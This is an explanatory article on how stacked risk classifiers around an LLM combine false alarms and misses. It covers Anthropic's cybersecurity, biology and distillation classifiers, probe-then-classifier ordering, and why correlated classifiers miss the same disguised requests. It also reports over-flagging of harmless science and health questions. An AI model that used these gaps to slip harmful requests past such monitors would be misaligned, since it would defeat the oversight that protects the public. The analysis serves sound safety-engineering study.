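# Stacking several narrow risk classifiers: what happens to errors and coverage

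## What is a stack of narrow risk classifiers?

A narrow risk classifier is an automated check that looks for one kind of harm in the text passing through an AI system, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer. It returns a score or a yes/no verdict. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, which power chatbots and coding assistants) often run several of these classifiers on the same traffic, alongside the main model, and use a rule to combine the results into one decision. The classifiers and the rule together form a stack. A flag is a positive verdict from any classifier, correct or not.

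Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, runs behind a stack of narrow risk classifiers. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists four types. The cybersecurity classifiers cover offensive work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), hunting for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, and penetration testing. The biology classifiers cover dual-use requests, which could help develop medicines or weapons, in areas like virology, toxicology and molecular design. A third type covers a small set of tasks in frontier LLM development, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips. The fourth covers distillation, defined here as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model.

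The system's response to a flag depends on which type of classifier raised it. A cybersecurity flag sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, while a biology or LLM-development flag sends it to Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The weaker model answers in the same conversation, under a notice that the model has changed, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. If a distillation classifier flags a request, the system blocks it without a fallback. The weaker model has its own safety checks, so a request can still be blocked after falling back.

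The classifiers check all of the model's input, including memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. A paragraph in a document the user never opened can therefore trigger a flag. The flagged text stays in the conversation, so after the user switches back to Opus 5.5, even a harmless question may trigger the same classifier again.

### Why build several classifiers instead of one?

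Much of the appeal of a stack is that a developer can assemble it from parts, so each new model gets the checks that its abilities call for in each domain. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model's cybersecurity safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, while its biology safeguards are the broader ones that Anthropic first built for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model from a separate line. Opus 5 has no LLM-development classifier.

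Each domain also needs its own training data. Little of the data for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1, for example, would help train a classifier for toxins. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the developers started with a set of harmful exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) that worried them most, and then attacks from automated testers. They weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because they think widespread abuse depends on those.

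Developers can then update each classifier on its own schedule. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its biology classifier could not yet distinguish dangerous requests from the rest precisely enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the rules for what this one classifier should flag, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

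Divided ownership is probably another reason, though there is less public evidence for it. Judging whether a question about growing a virus is dangerous takes a virologist, and judging an exploit takes a security engineer, so it makes sense for different people to maintain the two rulebooks.

A provider can also loosen one check for people who have a good reason to do the work it blocks. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos relaxes some of the domain checks for vetted users. Biologists apply through one programme and security professionals through another. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Opus 5.5. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the second adds penetration testing and exploit development, and the third is for teams with authority to test critical systems like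 power grids. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion. On some plans an administrator assigns access by role or workspace, so two colleagues at one company can send the same request to the same model and face different stacks.

### Counting the errors of one classifier

Most classifiers of this kind produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the classifier flags a request. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100,000 requests a score between 0 and 1, and 100 of the requests are harmful. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the same pattern as real ones.

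| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 99,800 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. It depends on the users, not the classifier.

At the middle threshold, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests, so its recall is 90%. Medical researchers call recall sensitivity, and statisticians also call it the true positive rate. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, which is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

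Precision looks at the same counts from the other side. It is the share of flags that land on something harmful (doctors speak of positive predictive value). Of the 1,089 flags at this threshold, 90 are correct, which gives a precision of 8.3%. Eleven flags in twelve are false alarms, from a classifier that is right about 99% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones. The base rate causes this. In symbols, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

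precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, the same classifier's precision rises to 48%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and almost any classifier will look precise on a test set that is half harmful.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 7 more harmful requests but also stops 3,996 more harmless ones, about 570 false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 adds only about 45 per extra catch. This ratio usually rises as the threshold falls, because the harmful requests still getting through are the ones that look most like ordinary traffic.

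Anthropic describes the same choice as the width of a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier flags even though they are probably fine. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that a wider margin causes more false positives but gives more confidence that real harm will be caught, and that it made the margin wider on Fable 5 than on earlier models. Opus 5.5 also has a wider cybersecurity margin, which Anthropic calls temporary.

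Retraining a classifier differs from moving its threshold, though both can appear as a shift in the boundary. Moving the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other, while a better classifier can reduce false alarms at the same recall. Anthropic sought this improvement in its August biology update, and it attributes the change to a classifier that had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Distinguishing retraining from a threshold change requires more than a fall in fallbacks; it also requires recall before and after, measured on the same harmful examples. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't quantify recall.

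All of these measures also depend on how someone has defined harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two. Penetration testing falls into the second group even when the tester has a signed contract, so flagging it is correct under the written policy but a false alarm to the tester. Low-risk dual use is even less clear, because Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Two people could therefore count the same logs honestly and report different false positive rates.

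### Partitioned and redundant stacks

In a partitioned stack, each classifier targets a different risk, as with the four categories on Opus 5.5. In a redundant stack, several classifiers target the same risk, in the hope that one will catch another's errors.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity check contains a redundant pair of classifiers. The first is a probe, a small detector that works from the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe screens all traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate LLM classifier. The decision to block is based on both results.

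Suppose two classifiers each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a flag from either one blocks a request. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is optimistic. If both look for hacking, a hacking request gets through only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If one looks for hacking and the other for dangerous biology, a hacking request still gets through 10% of the time, because the biology classifier wasn't trained to recognise it. In both arrangements, a harmless request has about a 2% chance of being blocked, roughly double the rate for one classifier. The second classifier reduces missed hacking requests only in the redundant pair; in the partitioned pair, it adds coverage of a second risk instead.

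The two cases are easy to confuse. Much of what people know about ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined), including the familiar results about majority votes and averaging, concerns models that all answer the same question. Those results can apply to two hacking classifiers, but not to a hacking classifier and a biology classifier. A developer who adds a fifth category to a partitioned stack should not expect it to reduce the first four risks.

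Real stacks mix the two designs. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the same four risk areas as on Opus 5.5, so the stack on Fable 5.1 is partitioned across risks and redundant within at least one of them. Some requests also fall under two risk areas. For example, code for taking over a DNA synthesis machine is relevant to both the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, so it has two chances of being flagged, while most requests have one.

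Even within a single risk, the order of the checks affects what redundancy can achieve. Fable 5.1's LLM classifier runs only on traffic that the probe flags, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. The 1% in the example above would not apply to it. The checks on a fallback model have the same limit, because they run only on requests that some classifier has already flagged. Anthropic has other layers that might act on a request the classifiers missed, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring after the fact, but these are not classifiers in the stack.

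### The any-flag rule

By default, a stack usually combines verdicts with the any-flag rule, or logical OR, which blocks a request if at least one classifier flags it. A flag in any of the four categories likewise stops Opus 5.5 from answering, but the category determines whether the result is a fallback or a block. Anthropic's help page gives no order of precedence for a request that draws two different flags.

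For a partitioned stack, flagging a request when any one classifier flags it seems to be the only sensible default. A majority vote would be absurd, since a request for help with a toxin should trigger the biology classifier but not the other three, and the absence of flags from those three is no evidence that the request is safe. For redundant classifiers, alternatives include requiring two flags or adding up the scores.

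Under the any-flag rule, however, a harmless request must pass every classifier in the stack, so each added classifier brings its own false alarms, including for users who never ask about the category it covers. The total number of harmless requests flagged grows more slowly when the classifiers flag the same ones.

When classifiers cover the same risk, the important figure for misses is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that every relevant classifier misses. It was 1% in the example only because the errors were independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same disguised request. If they do, the second adds much less than its own recall suggests.

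Some harms fall outside every classifier's category. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers exclude captcha solving, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets and fraud that involves no malware, among other things. Separate classifiers block some of these excluded activities, and Anthropic does not consider the rest harmful. If a harm has no classifier, the any-flag rule catches it only when another classifier flags it by accident, and lowering the other classifiers' thresholds is a poor way to make that happen.

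## How fast do false alarms add up?

Under the any-flag rule, a stack blocks a harmless request if even one classifier wrongly flags it. If five classifiers each have a false positive rate of 2%, each one wrongly flags 200 out of 10,000 harmless requests. The total number blocked depends on how much those five groups of 200 overlap.

If all five classifiers flag the same 200 requests, the stack blocks 2% of the traffic. It can't block fewer, since one flag is enough. If no request draws two flags, the stack blocks 1,000, or 10%. It can't block more, because the classifiers raised only 1,000 flags between them. The same reasoning works for unequal rates. Writing *f*₁ to *f*ₙ for the single false positive rates and *F* for the stack's:

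largest single rate ≤ *F* ≤ *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

However the classifiers' errors are related, the stack's false alarm rate is at least the highest rate of any single classifier and at most the sum of all their rates, a limit called the union bound. With one classifier at 5% and four at 1%, the total is between 5% and 9%, and improving the four better classifiers can't bring it below 5%.

Getting a single number takes an assumption about overlap, and the usual one is independence. UCSF course notes on medical testing explain that this has to hold separately among people with the disease and people without it. For a stack's false alarms, that means looking only at harmless requests: a flag from one classifier must not change the chance of a flag from another. Each request then passes one classifier with probability 0.98 and all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.904, so the stack blocks 9.6%.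 In general:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ)

The result is close to the 10% maximum because independent errors rarely coincide when each classifier's rate is as low as 2%. Any two of the classifiers would both flag about 4 harmless requests in 10,000. There are ten pairs, so overlap reduces the number of harmless requests flagged by only about 40, from 1,000 to 960.

| Classifiers at 2% each | Complete overlap | Independent | No overlap |
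|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| 20 | 2% | 33.2% | 40% |

Real classifiers probably overlap more than this, because some harmless requests look suspicious to several of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests mix raw code with chemical names, and each classifier flags a random fifth of those and nothing else. Each still has a 2% false positive rate, but together they block only 6.7% of all requests. However, they block two thirds of the mixed requests, so people who send those get much worse service.

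The format of a text, such as a messy web page, could cause false alarms in several classifiers at once, though not necessarily in all of them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Changing only the format of the input shifted the detectors' false positive rates. Some over-flagged the output of software tools, while four had rates near zero on both agent benchmarks.

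When each classifier in a stack covers a separate topic, their false alarms can overlap less than they would by chance, which raises the combined false-alarm rate. For example, a harmless question about fever lies near the biology boundary and one about firewalls lies near the cybersecurity boundary, so the two classifiers' false alarms tend to fall on different requests. For five classifiers with false-alarm rates of 2% each, this can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the combined rate expected if their errors were independent.

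### Do five guards at 90% accuracy block 41% of legitimate requests?

Advice to developers includes a much larger figure. According to Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the software company Splunk's website, chaining five guards that are each 90% accurate blocks 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9⁵). Bhavsar's longer *Production Guardrails for AI* presents the same calculation as the chance that a legitimate response passes all five.

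Accuracy, however, is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a classifier gets right. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier with 81% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 90% accuracy, and so does one with 99% recall and a 19% false positive rate. Five independent classifiers of the first kind block 4.9% of harmless requests, and five of the second kind block 65%. On live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, accuracy almost equals the share of harmless requests that pass, so the substitution would cause little error. But developers usually measure accuracy on labelled test sets with a much larger share of harmful items.

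Even if each of the five guards has a 10% false positive rate, their combined rate can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If all the false alarms came from the same fifth of the harmless traffic, and each guard flagged a random half of that fifth, the five together would block 19% of harmless traffic. A combined rate of 41% is therefore possible, but 90% accuracy per guard doesn't imply it.

Bhavsar's practical target, a cumulative false positive rate below 2%, is more useful. Five independent classifiers with equal false positive rates would need about 0.4% each to meet it. His longer guide suggests considering an evaluator for live blocking once its accuracy exceeds 95% and its false positive rate is below 5%. Five independent evaluators with false positive rates just under 5% would together block nearly 23% of harmless requests, more than ten times the target.

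He also cites a measurement by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that one platform's input guardrails blocked 14% of benign prompts, mostly requests for code review.

### How many of the flags are right?

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the five-classifier stack has 90% recall overall. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the stack flags 90 of them. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the stack's false-positive rate is 9.6%, so it also flags about 96,070 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Precision is 90 out of 96,160, so about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct.

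Perfect recall would barely help, since it would add only 10 correct flags per million requests. For half of the flags to be right, the stack's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms per million requests. A flag from the original stack makes a request roughly nine times as likely to be harmful as before, but harmful requests are so rare that the flagged request is still almost certainly harmless. A flag may justify sending the request to a weaker model, but it's poor grounds for banning the user.

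Adding classifiers lowers precision when they target harms that hardly ever occur in the traffic. If the 100 harmful requests divide evenly among five risks, one classifier alone catches 18 of its 20 and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so about 1 in 1,100 of its flags is correct. The full stack has about the same precision because each further classifier adds correct flags too. If all 100 requests belong to one risk, about 1 in 220 flags from that risk's classifier is correct, and adding the other four classifiers lowers this to 1 in 1,000.

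Bhavsar's longer guide describes the false positive rate as how many blocked requests were acceptable, and recommends keeping it under 2%. If the rate is a share of blocked requests, as this wording implies, the stack needs precision above 98%. At this base rate, that allows about two false alarms per million requests.

### Many checks in one session

People usually send more than one request per session, and Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. With five classifiers, a session of twenty requests has 100 chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless sessions would be flagged at least once. At 0.1% per check, 9.5% of them would still be flagged.

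Splitting a long document into segments also multiplies the number of checks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting prompt injection in what web agents read, includes 120 web pages divided into 806 segments, an average of 6.7 per page. One combination of detectors had a false positive rate of 2.48% per segment. If errors were independent and one flagged segment were enough to flag the page, about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger a false alarm. This page-level figure is calculated because the benchmark measured errors only per segment.

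Independence is a poor assumption within a conversation because the classifiers process much of the same text at every turn. Text that passed once will probably pass again, and flagged text may trigger the same classifier again. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how many sessions get flagged, though those that do may get flagged many times.

Because of this clustering, converting between false alarm rates per request, per session and per user requires knowing how the flags are distributed. For example, 1,000 users might each have ten sessions of ten requests, and the classifiers might raise 1,000 false alarms among those 100,000 requests.

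| Share affected | One false alarm per user | Every request from 10 users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1% | 1% |
| Sessions | 10% | 1% |
| Users | 100% | 1% |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If flags are independent, a 5% session rate corresponds to flagging about 1% of requests in five-request sessions, or about 0.05% in 100-request sessions. The reported figure includes correct flags, so we can't calculate the false positive rate from it alone.

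Reported improvements also use different units. Besides the 85% cut in biology fallbacks, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These figures don't show which classifier improved more. If a biology session that used to draw twenty flags now draws three, flags have fallen by 85% but the number of affected sessions hasn't changed.

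The false positive rate in one field can also be much higher than the average over all sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5 in which its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards interfered. The drop doesn't directly measure the false positive rate, but its size suggests that the classifiers interrupted a large share of the questions. The 5% average would therefore be a poor guide for someone who uses the model for science.

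### What cancer screening measured

Cancer screening offers direct evidence on repeated checks because researchers have followed the same people through years of tests. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell et al., 2009) analysed results from 68,436 people aged 55 to 74 in the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) trial. Both sexes had chest X-rays and flexible sigmoidoscopy, a camera examination of the lower bowel. Men also had a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test and a rectal examination, and women had a blood test and an ultrasound scan for ovarian cancer. The schedule allowed 14 tests over three years.

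After 14 tests, the estimated chance of at least one false positive was 60.4% for men and 48.8% for women. These estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for tests people didn't take. A second method gave 57.2% and 44.1%. The shares who actually had a false positive were lower, at 50.9% and 35.3%, because not everyone took every test.

The supplementary tables from Croswell and colleagues give each test's false positive rate when people first took it, so we can check the independence formula.

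| Tests | Formula | Trial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Men, four different tests | 39% | 36.7% |
| Women, four different tests | 27% | 26.2% |
| Men, four chest X-rays | 32% | 22.3% |
| Women, four chest X-rays | 28% | 21.5% |
| Men, four PSA tests | 20% | 12.9% |
| Men, all 14 tests | 76% | 60.4% |
| Women, all 14 tests | 60% | 48.8% |

The formula's estimate is only slightly too high for four different tests, but it is much less accurate when the same test is repeated. Croswell and colleagues suggest that some healthy people have a lasting, harmless abnormality that a test can detect. The first round would flag many of these people, and those remaining would be less likely to have a first false alarm later. By analogy, the formula may be fairly accurate for different classifiers reading one request but inaccurate for one classifier repeatedly reading similar material, although the classifiers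 in a stack may have more in common than an X-ray and a blood test.

Mammography shows the same decline. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the chance of a false positive was 4.07% at the first visit and then mostly between 1.4% and 2.2% among women who had not yet had one. The cumulative figure after ten visits was 18.2%, well below the 34% the formula gives if the first-visit rate is used for all ten. Multiplying the pass rates is still correct if each rate comes from the women who passed all the earlier visits. The ten-visit figure was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for those without.

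Few studies run for decades, so estimating false positives over a long screening programme usually takes a model. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* (Haug and Coupé, 2020) simulated people taking a non-invasive bowel cancer test from age 50 to 74. It used a Markov model, which moves an imaginary population between states such as "no false positive so far" and "has a growth" one year at a time. With a 2% false positive rate per test, 26,260 of every 100,000 people had at least one false positive when screened every year, compared with 15,102 when screened every two years.

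With a 2% false positive rate per test, 25 independent tests would give a person a 40% chance of at least one false positive. This version of the model also assumes independence, but its total is lower because some of the 100,000 people already had growths at 50, and others die or develop growths before having a first false positive. Among people free of growths at 50, Haug and Coupé put the risk at about 30% for yearly testing and 18% for testing every two years. When they also assumed that anyone with an earlier correct negative had a 1% false positive rate instead of 2%, the totals per 100,000 fell by about 40%, to 15,463 for yearly testing and 8,853 for testing every two years.

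The base model gives 89 false positives per 1,000 people over five rounds, close to the 91 to 98 observed in Italian data. This supports the overall size of the estimate, but it's a weak test of independence because Haug and Coupé had to assume the test's false positive rate (2.5% in this comparison). A higher first-round rate with some dependence could produce a similar total.

An AI service's average flag rate can fall without any improvement in its classifiers if the most frequently flagged users leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

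In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2023) applied the independence formula to a lifetime of American screening for eleven diseases. They estimated an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive for a baseline group of women and 38.9% for men. Adding routine prostate tests, a repeated test with a 10% false positive rate, raised the men's figure to 74.2%. White and Algeri regard their estimates as lower bounds because they left out individual risk factors. However, the PLCO and mammography results suggest the estimates could instead be too high, because the formula overestimated the risk whenever people repeated the same test.

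The totals also depend on what counts as a false alarm and how long people are followed. The PLCO analysis treated advanced bowel growths as correct findings, and 43.1% of participants had at least one false positive. Counting less advanced growths as correct too lowers that to 39.5%, while counting only cancer raises it to 45.2%. In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, a report on the NHS-Galleri trial, 54 of the 303 people with a first-round "false positive" were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds. AI developers face a similar difficulty when a request looks harmless until later requests reveal its purpose.

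### What blood panels measured

A standard blood panel is closer to a stack, because the laboratory runs many tests on one sample. Laboratories usually aim to set each test's normal range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people. Each test therefore flags 5% of healthy people by design, and the formula predicts that 64% of healthy people will have at least one abnormal result on a 20-test panel. Doctors have long repeated such estimates. bpac's *Best tests?*, written for New Zealand doctors, puts the chance at almost 50% for 12 tests.

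Phillips and Thompson (1980), in *Multi-Test Screening and the Chances of Being Normal*, compared the formula with results from three groups of people who reported being healthy. With 8 tests, it predicted that 33.7% would have at least one abnormal result, and 20.6% did. The predicted and actual figures were 51.2% and 37.1% with 14 tests, and 58.2% and 33.3% with 17. They attributed the overestimates to two failed assumptions, because many blood measurements rise and fall together and the normal ranges don't reliably exclude 5% of healthy people.

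In *The Determination and Interpretation of Reference Intervals for Multichannel Serum Chemistry Tests*, Mold, Aspy and colleagues (1998) examined 20 blood tests taken by 8,758 members of an Oklahoma insurance plan. At least one result was abnormal for 4,498 people, or 51%. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of an abnormal result, the expected share would be 64%. But only 4.0% of single results were abnormal, which lowers the expected share to about 56%. Much of the gap between 64% and 51% may look like the effect of overlap between tests, but it comes from assuming too high a rate for each test. Some participants were also ill, so 51% probably overstates the share with a false alarm.

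The formula can also predict too few abnormal results. Mold, Aspy and Lawler (1998), in *Outcomes of an Insurance Company-Sponsored Multichannel Chemistry Screening Initiative*, followed 2,249 people from the same programme and included their cholesterol and other blood fats. Of these people, 89% had at least one abnormal result, compared with the 72% predicted for 25 independent tests that each flag 5% of people. The limits for blood fats flagged more than 5%. Total cholesterol alone was abnormal in 62% of people, so the figure for the whole panel had to be at least that high.

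Fable 5's first biology classifier similarly set a minimum false-alarm rate for anyone with a health question. Anthropic says its August update was meant to stop the classifier from flagging everyday uses such as understanding symptoms and interpreting lab results.

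## How much does a second classifier catch that the first one missed?

When two classifiers watch for the same risk and tend to make the same errors, they wrongly block fewer users than if their errors differed, but the second one catches little that the first one missed.

Suppose a developer tests two hacking classifiers on 1,000 harmful requests and each misses 100. They might both miss the same 100, or there might be no request that both miss. Independent errors would give the 1% joint miss rate from the earlier example, or 10 requests. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and error correlation φ (phi), the general formula is:

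joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two classifiers' errors are independent, their joint miss rate is *m*₁*m*₂, the product of their individual miss rates. If the errors are correlated, the joint miss rate also includes their covariance, which is the correlation times √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). For two classifiers with 10% miss rates, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points and brings the joint miss rate to 4.6%.

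| Error correlation (φ) | Requests both miss, out of 1,000 | Second classifier's catches among the first's 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

When both classifiers have the same miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation φ, the second catches a share (1 − *m*)(1 − φ) of what the first one missed. With uncorrelated misses, that share would equal the second classifier's recall, 1 − *m*. A correlation of 0.4 therefore reduces the extra catches by 40%.

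Assuming independence causes a larger error when the classifiers are good. Two independent classifiers with 1% miss rates would both miss 1 harmful request in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.4, they would both miss about 41, so the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 41, compared with 4.6 for the weaker pair.

Phi is also easy to misread when the miss rates differ. If one classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the other misses 30%, phi can't go above 0.51. At that value the weaker classifier misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no more harmful requests, even though 0.51 looks like a moderate correlation.

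### Why would separate classifiers miss the same items?

The standard explanation comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority output wins. Engineers hoped that the teams' mistakes would be independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that working separately doesn't guarantee this, because some inputs are harder than others.

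They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. If this share is θ for some input, two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the rate of joint failure expected under independence, and the variance is the amount by which the actual rate exceeds it. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs picked this way fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of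 tosses instead of 25%.

For classifiers, θ is the chance that a classifier of a given type misses a particular harmful item. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests are plain, and each classifier has a 2% chance of missing each one. The other 100 are well disguised, and the chance of missing each of those is 82%. Each classifier then misses 100 requests on average, 18 plain and 82 disguised. If the two classifiers err independently on any single request, both miss about 68, nearly all of them disguised, for a joint miss rate of 6.8%. The error correlation is 0.64, and it comes entirely from mixing plain requests with disguised ones.

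Adding more classifiers of the same sort reduces misses slowly. Three together miss 5.5% of harmful requests, and ten miss 1.4%. It takes twelve to get below the 1% that two independent classifiers would miss. If each has a 2% false positive rate and the false alarms are independent, those twelve would block 21.5% of harmless requests. And if some harmful requests have a difficulty of 100%, no number of similar classifiers will catch them.

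In Eckhardt and Lee's example, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, having five of them vote would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model the cut was about two. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs in the model, compared with five under independence. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they made up the distribution behind these figures, but the formula holds for any distribution.

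Classifiers with low miss rates can still make strongly correlated errors if nearly all their misses fall in a small group of hard requests. In this model, errors are independent when each classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful request, even if it misses 30% of them. Improving a classifier can therefore raise the correlation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which Bev Littlewood co-wrote, examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. In the example above, suppose a developer retrains both classifiers until they catch every plain request. Each one's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 6.76% to 6.72%. As a result, the second classifier catches 18% of the first one's misses, down from 32%.

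The joint miss rate also depends on how common the hard items are. An adversary picks the items that the classifiers miss, so the average miss rate on ordinary data is lower than the rate under attack.

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same pool, so whatever is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to programs developed in deliberately different ways. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), Littlewood and Miller argued that turning any shared specification into code creates some correlation, but that varying the development method may still improve reliability.

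When an item can be harder for one method than for the other, the formula uses the covariance between the two difficulties instead of the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose one classifier misses 82% of coded slang and 2% of everything else, while the other misses 82% of requests buried in long documents and 2% of everything else. If each hard group makes up 10% of the harmful requests and the groups don't overlap, each classifier misses 10% overall. Together they miss 0.36%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. An activation probe paired with a classifier that reads the text may come closer to this pattern than two text classifiers do.

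### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program?

Knight and Leveson published a direct test in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the project with each other.

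Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that a shared set of tests wouldn't filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If the programs failed independently at these rates, two or more would fail on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, roughly ten times as many. At least three programs failed on 704 of them, and eight programs failed on two of them.

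In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other got wrong. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323, so as a backup it would have caught none of those errors. The Irvine program was correct on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and if their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

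About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults turned up at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer because of rounding. In a questionnaire, the students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. All of this fits the idea of varying difficulty. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and testing may remove the one-off faults and leave the shared ones.

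The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that a more disciplined UCLA study had found very few identical faults.

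Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can still cause failures on the same input. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own short specification. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

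This account comes from one side of the dispute. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, later described fault correlation as still debatable, and Lyu was one of the original critics. But Knight and Leveson had run a statistical test of whether separately written programs fail independently, and they could find no such test in the UCLA study.

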